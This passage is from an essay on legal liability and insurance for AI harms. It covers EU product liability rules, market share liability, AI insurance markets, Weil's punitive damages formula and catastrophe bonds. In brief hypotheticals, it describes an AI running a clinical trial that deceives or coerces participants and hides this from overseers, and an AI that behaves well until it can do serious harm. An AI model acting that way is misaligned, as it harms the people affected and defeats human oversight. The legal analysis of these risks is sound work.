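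Lior's proposed duty to warn is compatible with strict liability for what an AI system does. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the alleged wrong is the company's failure to warn, which a rule that makes principals pay for their agents' acts would not necessarily cover. Her other example is harder to separate from strict liability. The father of Jonathan Gavalas is suing Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to kill himself. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. Lior's earlier strict liability rule would let the father recover for the chatbot's conduct without proving that Google was careless. In 2026 she did not mention that rule and presented the duty to warn as an alternative or complement to product liability.

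### The EU's rules on defective products

The EU has chosen strict liability but still requires a defect. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects. Information is not a product, so courts may have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous advice is a defect in the software or merely information.

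Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for some losses: death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data they do not use for work. Financial loss alone, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not qualify. The rejected applicants in Lior's hiring example would therefore need a claim under some other law, as would Sebastian Heyneman for the sponsorship his AI agent agreed to in Davos.

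Under the EU directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it and whether it keeps learning after sale. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. Warnings cannot make a defective product safe, which answers Lior's complaint that sellers can protect themselves with a long list of warnings. The arrival of a better product does not by itself make an older one defective, whereas in Abbott's later stage better machines would steadily raise the standard.

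Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2024), the victim must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but the articles on evidence make this easier. Suppose the family sued the guard robot's manufacturer. Once they had presented enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court could order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as sensor logs, and to present it in a form they could understand. The court would presume a defect if the manufacturer failed to comply, if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it had obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the robot was defective and the injury was typical of that defect, the court would also presume the causal link.

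Another presumption addresses the black box problem. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the family need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, without having to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

The manufacturer can also ordinarily escape liability by proving that the defect arose after sale, unless software or a missing safety update within its control caused the defect. A hacker's exploitation of a defect does not reduce what the manufacturer owes, although the victim's own carelessness may. The most important defense for AI covers a defect that nobody could have discovered given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Under Lior's approach, the principal would have to pay in that case.

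The directive also differs in who can be held liable. A mall that only bought and used the robot would not be liable under it, however closely it supervised the patrols. The mall would count as a manufacturer if it had developed the robot for its own use or sold it under its own name. National laws may still let victims sue users on other grounds, such as negligence.

### Presumptions and market share liability

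Lior has proposed market share liability as another way to help victims who lack evidence. A victim who cannot tell which company made a harmful product may sue the main manufacturers, and each pays in proportion to its market share. California's highest court adopted the rule in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) for women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug that many companies sold in identical form and whose harm appeared years later. In 2024 Lior argued that the rule suits AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their models are similar, and some harms, for instance from AI-assisted gene editing, may take years to appear.

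The EU's presumptions help a victim who knows whose product hurt her but cannot show what was wrong with it, whereas market share liability helps a victim who does not know whose product it was. Under the directive, that second victim could claim only against a distributor that fails, within a month of being asked, to name either its supplier or a responsible company in the EU. Her claim would also expire after ten years, or 25 if the injury was slow to emerge.

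Market share liability would probably help fewer victims of AI than Lior hopes. As she notes, courts have rarely applied it outside the DES cases, partly because they require products to be interchangeable. Two chatbots with different training and safeguards are much less alike than two pills with the same formula. In the disputes she and others discuss, from the guard robot to Air Canada's chatbot, the victim knew which system was involved. Victims usually lack evidence of what went wrong inside the system, and the EU's rules on disclosure and presumptions are more useful for that problem.

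### National adoption

EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken only early steps, and five with no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. If a country is late, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

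The national laws will also differ. Reed Smith reported that Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the defense that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany will keep it for most products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that may make the presumption for complex cases easier to obtain. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so a robot already on patrol by then stays under the 1985 rules unless a later update or its own learning changes it substantially.

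### The withdrawn directive and Parliament's 2020 proposal

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims who sue for fault, including those who sue an AI system's user. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that the defendant was at fault and that the AI's output caused the damage, the court could also have presumed that the fault led to the output. The victim would still usually have had to prove fault, so the proposal was closer to ordinary negligence than to Lior's rule.

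The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). In a debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the center-right member Arba Kokalari said the EU's AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a law that also covers testing and development. The product liability directive may not cover those stages, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it did not market the product or put it into service.

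The European proposal closest to Lior's came from Parliament. In the October 2020 resolution that rejected legal personality for AI, Parliament asked the Commission to propose strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems. An operator was someone who had some control over the system's risks and benefited from running it, or who provided its data and continuing technical support. Like Lior's principals, several operators of one system would have been jointly and severally liable, and none could have escaped liability by proving that it had taken care or that the AI had acted autonomously. For other AI systems, the court would have presumed fault unless the operator proved otherwise.

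Lior would apply strict liability to every AI system. The European Parliament would have applied it only to systems on a high-risk list, so the family's claim against the mall would have depended on whether guard robots were listed. Parliament would also have required operators of listed systems to carry liability insurance, and would have capped what they owed. For deaths and injuries from a single operation of a system, all the victims would have shared at most 2 million euros.

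## Insurance, catastrophic risk and Weil's punitive damages

A cap on damages prevents victims of a large accident from being fully compensated, but removing it does not help them if the liable company cannot pay. Lior proposes liability insurance to cover the damages, and she expects insurers to prevent some accidents too. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, is more concerned with disasters too large for any company or insurer to pay for, and he wants AI developers to pay for that risk in advance.

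### How insurers might make AI safer

In *Insuring AI*, Lior (2022) wrote that scholars had argued over the right liability rule for AI while overlooking what insurers could do to regulate it. In slides from 2023, Lior listed an insurer's means of influence: pricing by risk, choosing whom to cover, designing the contract, managing claims, and advising customers on how to prevent losses. If the mall wanted cover for its guard robot, an insurer could charge less for a robot with a second sensor, require prompt software updates, exclude patrols in crowds, and pass on lessons from accidents at other malls. If the insurer refused cover, the mall might leave the robot in storage.

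Lior's historical model is the insurance of British textile mills. As Lior recounts in *Innovating Liability* (2023), fire insurers in the late eighteenth century understood the risks of homes and workshops but not of factories. At first their premiums often failed to cover their losses. They then gathered data, adjusted their prices and influenced the materials and design of the buildings they insured.

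Insurance can also make people less careful, because someone else bears the loss. Lior counts this problem, moral hazard, among insurance's drawbacks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes some insurers that have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, and others that have underpriced risk to win customers or encouraged customers to meet requirements only on paper and hide information. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, thinks insurance is most likely to reduce harm when it covers catastrophes that mainly hurt outsiders, since a company's customers give it little reason to prevent those. But Trout does not expect the right kind of insurance to appear unless the law requires it.

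In 2022, Lior made the more modest recommendation of extending existing insurance to AI without creating a special AI policy. Where the law already requires insurance, as it does for cars, the requirement would also apply to the AI version. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act did this in 2018 by extending existing motor insurance to self-driving cars. Lior did not support a comprehensive compulsory scheme for every business that makes or uses AI, and she expected most of them to buy insurance anyway because they were likely to be sued. She took no position on the liability rule, although she had argued for strict liability two years earlier. But she found that strict liability would give insurers the most influence, because it would push more businesses to buy insurance.

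Lior's objection to the Hand formula also applies to this plan. If nobody agrees on the probability or the size of AI harms, an insurer lacks the two figures it needs to set a premium. Unlike a court, an insurer can start with a guess and correct it at each renewal, as the fire insurers did. That method suits frequent, small accidents, but it doesn't work for a disaster that has never happened, because there are no past claims to correct the guess.

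### The market for AI insurance

For *E/Insuring the AI Age*, Lior (2025) interviewed underwriters, brokers and AI users. She asked whether AI needs its own insurance policies, whether existing ones leave dangerous gaps, and what legislators should do. Her interviewees closely linked the growth of AI-specific insurance to expected regulation and its large fines.

In *Unveiling the Quasi-Regulatory Landscape*, Lior, Madhok and Calam (2025) summarize related research that Lior carried out with the insurance broker WTW. Insurers have few past claims on which to base prices. Small insurers are moving faster than large ones. Munich Re has offered guarantees of AI performance since 2018, and Vouch began insuring start-ups against AI errors and discrimination claims in 2024. But many businesses have no policy tailored to AI and rely on cyber or professional liability policies. These often do not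 exclude AI, so they may cover it without mentioning it, which insurers call "silent" cover.

These findings only partly support Lior's 2022 plan. Existing policies seem to be absorbing much of the risk, as she predicted, and silent cover may pay a victim. But silent cover cannot make the AI safer, because an insurer that has not considered the risk has not priced it or attached conditions to it. Interviews also cannot establish whether insured companies have fewer accidents.

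In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) expect the market to fill the gaps, with insurers increasingly naming AI losses in their policies, as they did with cyber risks. Cyber insurance also started very small and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Abraham and Sharkey want courts to consider each type of loss separately, so that doubts about insuring other types do not affect the rules for bodily injury.

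Some insurers are moving away from covering AI. Since January 2026 they have been able to use standard clauses, drafted by the insurance data company Verisk, to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) distinguishes between risks that insurers choose to exclude and risks that private insurance cannot cover. An exclusion does not prove that a risk is uninsurable, because a specialist insurer may still cover it.

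Risks outside private insurance are a harder problem, partly because insurers need losses to be largely independent. If thousands of businesses rely on the same model, one fault could cause accidents at all of them on the same day. Lior recognized this in 2023, when she named three factors that predict whether insurers will offer cover: profit, regulation and the chance of many policies paying out at once. Abraham and Sharkey's forecast is convincing for an injury like the toddler's, but we can't infer much about a failure on that scale from the growth of cyber insurance.

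Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability makes people pay for the same insurance cover twice. Suppose the guard robot puts the child in hospital and the family's health insurance would cover the bill. Under strict liability, the mall must also insure against that bill, and it passes the premium on to the public through higher prices. Geistfeld accepts that strict liability might reduce accidents, but argues that potential victims would still be worse off if the extra insurance cost them more than the added safety was worth.

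This objection is strongest against Lior's hope that liability insurance will compensate victims efficiently. It is weaker for losses that health insurance does not cover, such as pain, and for victims who have no insurance. It is also weaker against Weil's proposal, because Weil mainly wants to deter developers from taking risks, and because a large enough disaster would overwhelm the victims' own insurers too.

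### Weil's punitive damages

Suppose an AI developer and its insurers could pay at most $10 billion. A disaster that caused $1 trillion of harm would cost them no more than one that caused $10 billion, so they would have no financial reason to prevent the additional harm. If the disaster also destroyed the courts, they would pay nothing. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposed three main changes: strict liability for training and deploying advanced AI, punitive damages after smaller accidents, and compulsory liability insurance.

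Weil bases strict liability on the existing rule for abnormally dangerous activities, under which someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger must pay for the resulting injuries even if they were careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues that the negligence inquiry is too narrow. After a collision, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip justified taking an SUV. Similarly, a court would ask whether an AI developer had run the standard tests, but not whether the developer should have released the system at all.

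Weil's rule covers only advanced systems that their developers do not fully understand or control, so it requires a distinction like the one Lior rejected between wild and tame AI. It probably would not cover the mall's guard robot. His argument does not depend on treating AI as an employee, although Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) write in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* that respondeat superior "could plausibly be extended to AI agents".

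Punitive damages are damages above the victim's loss, awarded to punish or deter. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that these damages should make up for the cases in which a wrongdoer escapes liability. Weil extends the idea to disasters after which nobody could collect. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug, deceives or coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its overseers.

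1. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages come to $10 million.
2. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion.
3. The expected loss from that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion.
4. Each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in ordinary damages.

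Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the punitive damages one victim receives, and N is the expected loss from disasters too large to compensate. CP is the victim's ordinary damages, and CT is the total ordinary damages expected from the developer's conduct. EP measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. EP would be 1 if precautions that halved the expected injury also halved that risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only 10 percent. EA is the average EP across all compensable injuries. In the clinical trial, N is $2 billion, each victim accounts for one hundredth of the total ordinary damages, and EP equals EA, so S is $20 million.

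The example works only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. If it had a 10 percent chance, a developer that would owe $2 billion after the accident would treat a $2 billion risk as if it cost $200 million. The formula can correct for this because CT is an expected figure, so it would fall from $10 million to $1 million and total punitive damages would rise to $20 billion. But Weil also suggests that courts could estimate CT from the harm the system actually did, which would undo the correction.

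A $20 billion award might be too large to collect. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk*, Weil said he understood that current insurance policies tend to cover no more than about $10 billion, though his paper had assumed insurers could cover up to $1 trillion. American regulators value a life at $10 million, so $10 billion would cover about 1,000 deaths.

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance in proportion to the harm their systems could cause. A developer could not deploy a system unless it found affordable insurance or raised enough capital from investors instead. This goes further than Lior's 2022 plan. Weil wants the requirement partly because some developers do not believe in catastrophic risk and would ignore the threat of damages, whereas an insurer that underestimates the risk loses money.

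### Whether small accidents reveal large risks

Weil's scheme depends on smaller accidents being much more likely than the catastrophes they warn of. He writes that if there are 1,000 "warning shots" for every catastrophe, punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If that loss is $10 billion, the maximum would be $10 trillion. With only ten warning shots per catastrophe, it would be $100 billion, less than the catastrophe in his own example. He says he has no strong reason to think warning shots will be rare, but he does not estimate how common they will be.

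Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the large risk. The formula partly guards against this. If a developer halves its expected small accidents but leaves N unchanged, the punitive damages for each remaining accident double. But if it eliminates them entirely, it pays nothing. An AI system that behaved well until it could do serious harm would also cause no small accidents, and such systems are among the dangers that most concern Weil.

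Courts would then have to estimate N. Weil suggests that experts test whether a system could cause particular disasters, estimate how likely each one is, and add up the expected harm. They would have to judge the risk as it appeared at the time of deployment. Another obstacle is that in almost every state, damages for a death exclude the value of the life to the person who died. Taken literally, that rule would put the damages for quick and painless human extinction at zero. Weil doubts that a court would go so far, but wants legislatures to change the rule.

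Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their systems. Under Weil's formula, a developer's own safety tests could become evidence for a larger award. The formula also counts what the developer should have known, but a court may struggle to determine what a test would have found if nobody ran it. Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who prefers negligence to strict liability, concludes that government or independent experts must check developers' work before any harm occurs.

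### Foreseeability and the singularity

Weil agrees with Lior that courts should ask only whether the general type of harm was foreseeable. In the AXRP interview, he contrasted misalignment with the case of a driver who cuts off another car, which is then hit by someone else two miles down the road. The first driver is not liable, because nobody could have foreseen that collision.

In 2024 Lior extended the argument to catastrophes. She cited Nick Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser's scenario of an AI that uses up the earth's resources to make paperclips. She called it science fiction for the moment, but thought it showed that catastrophic risks were foreseeable. Weil expected courts to apply existing doctrine inconsistently, but Lior was more confident that it would produce the right result.

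This shared view would help victims recover ordinary damages. Weil's punitive damages also require an estimate of the catastrophe's probability, and a court can find a catastrophe foreseeable in general terms without having one. In his clinical trial example, changing the probability from one in 500 to one in a million would reduce the total punitive damages from $2 billion to $1 million.

Lior's main proposal in *Insuring AI* is to build on existing insurance. Such policies have coverage limits, so extending them to AI would not give a developer more reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster than a $10 billion one. The paper later devotes about two pages to the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and escapes human control.

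### Legal limits on punitive damages

American law would probably not allow Weil's award today. Courts generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and a developer can be strictly liable without either. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a $145 million punitive award added to $1 million in ordinary damages. It said that few punitive awards of ten times the ordinary damages or more would satisfy due process. The ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1, and a limit of nine to one would reduce the $2 billion award to $90 million.

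*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) may be a greater obstacle. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people who are not parties to the case. It accepted that courts may consider harm that could have happened, but described this as potential harm to the plaintiff. Most of the people who would have died in the catastrophe Weil envisions are not parties to the lawsuit.

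Weil told AXRP that courts were unlikely to abandon the malice requirement, and he looks mainly to legislatures, which could warn developers in advance. A state legislature could remove the requirement, but neither it nor Congress could override the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution. A mandatory charge on risky AI, set by statute and paid to the government, might avoid the constitutional problem, but it would not be punitive damages.

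State law may also prevent insurers from paying the award. California and New York, among other states, do not let liability insurance cover punitive damages, because the wrongdoer would then escape the punishment. Where that rule applied, the developer would have to pay the award from its own assets, and the insurer would have no reason to monitor the catastrophic risk. Weil relies on insurers to restrain overconfident developers, so his plan needs legislatures to allow such cover.

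### Public insurance and catastrophe bonds

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that developers might respond to such unpredictable awards by investing in lawyers instead of safety. Trout would have the government charge developers a fee for each large training run and insure them against disasters. The government would set the fee by surveying experts, with payments designed to reward honest answers. The fee would give developers a reason to reduce the risk even if no small accident ever happened. But the experts would be estimating much the same probability as Weil's juries, without the evidence that a failure provides.

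In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout also proposed that developers alone should be strictly liable for AI catastrophes, up to a cap, and should have to insure against them. The proposal is based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what American nuclear operators owe after an accident. Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits liability in practice, so a cap well above what a developer could pay, backed by compulsory insurance, would be an improvement. Weil rejects this approach because the public bears any loss above the cap. He thinks that may be tolerable for nuclear plants, which regulators know how to make safe, but not for advanced AI.

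In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil turn to investors as another source of money, proposing catastrophe bonds like those that already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate fund, and the developer would pay them interest. If a specified AI disaster occurred, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose some or all of their money. A developer with a better safety rating from independent assessors would pay less interest, so it would have a reason to be careful before any accident occurred.

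Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of the fund a year and would demand interest of 10 to 14 percent. Five developers paying $10 million each could then support a fund of $350 million to $500 million. The 2 percent is a guess, because there is no record of such disasters. AI shares would probably fall at the same time as the bonds, which makes the bonds less attractive than hurricane bonds. Reti and Weil hope the market will reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Even then, investors could lose only what they had put in, so the interest they demanded would not reflect how far the damage from a disaster might exceed $5 billion.
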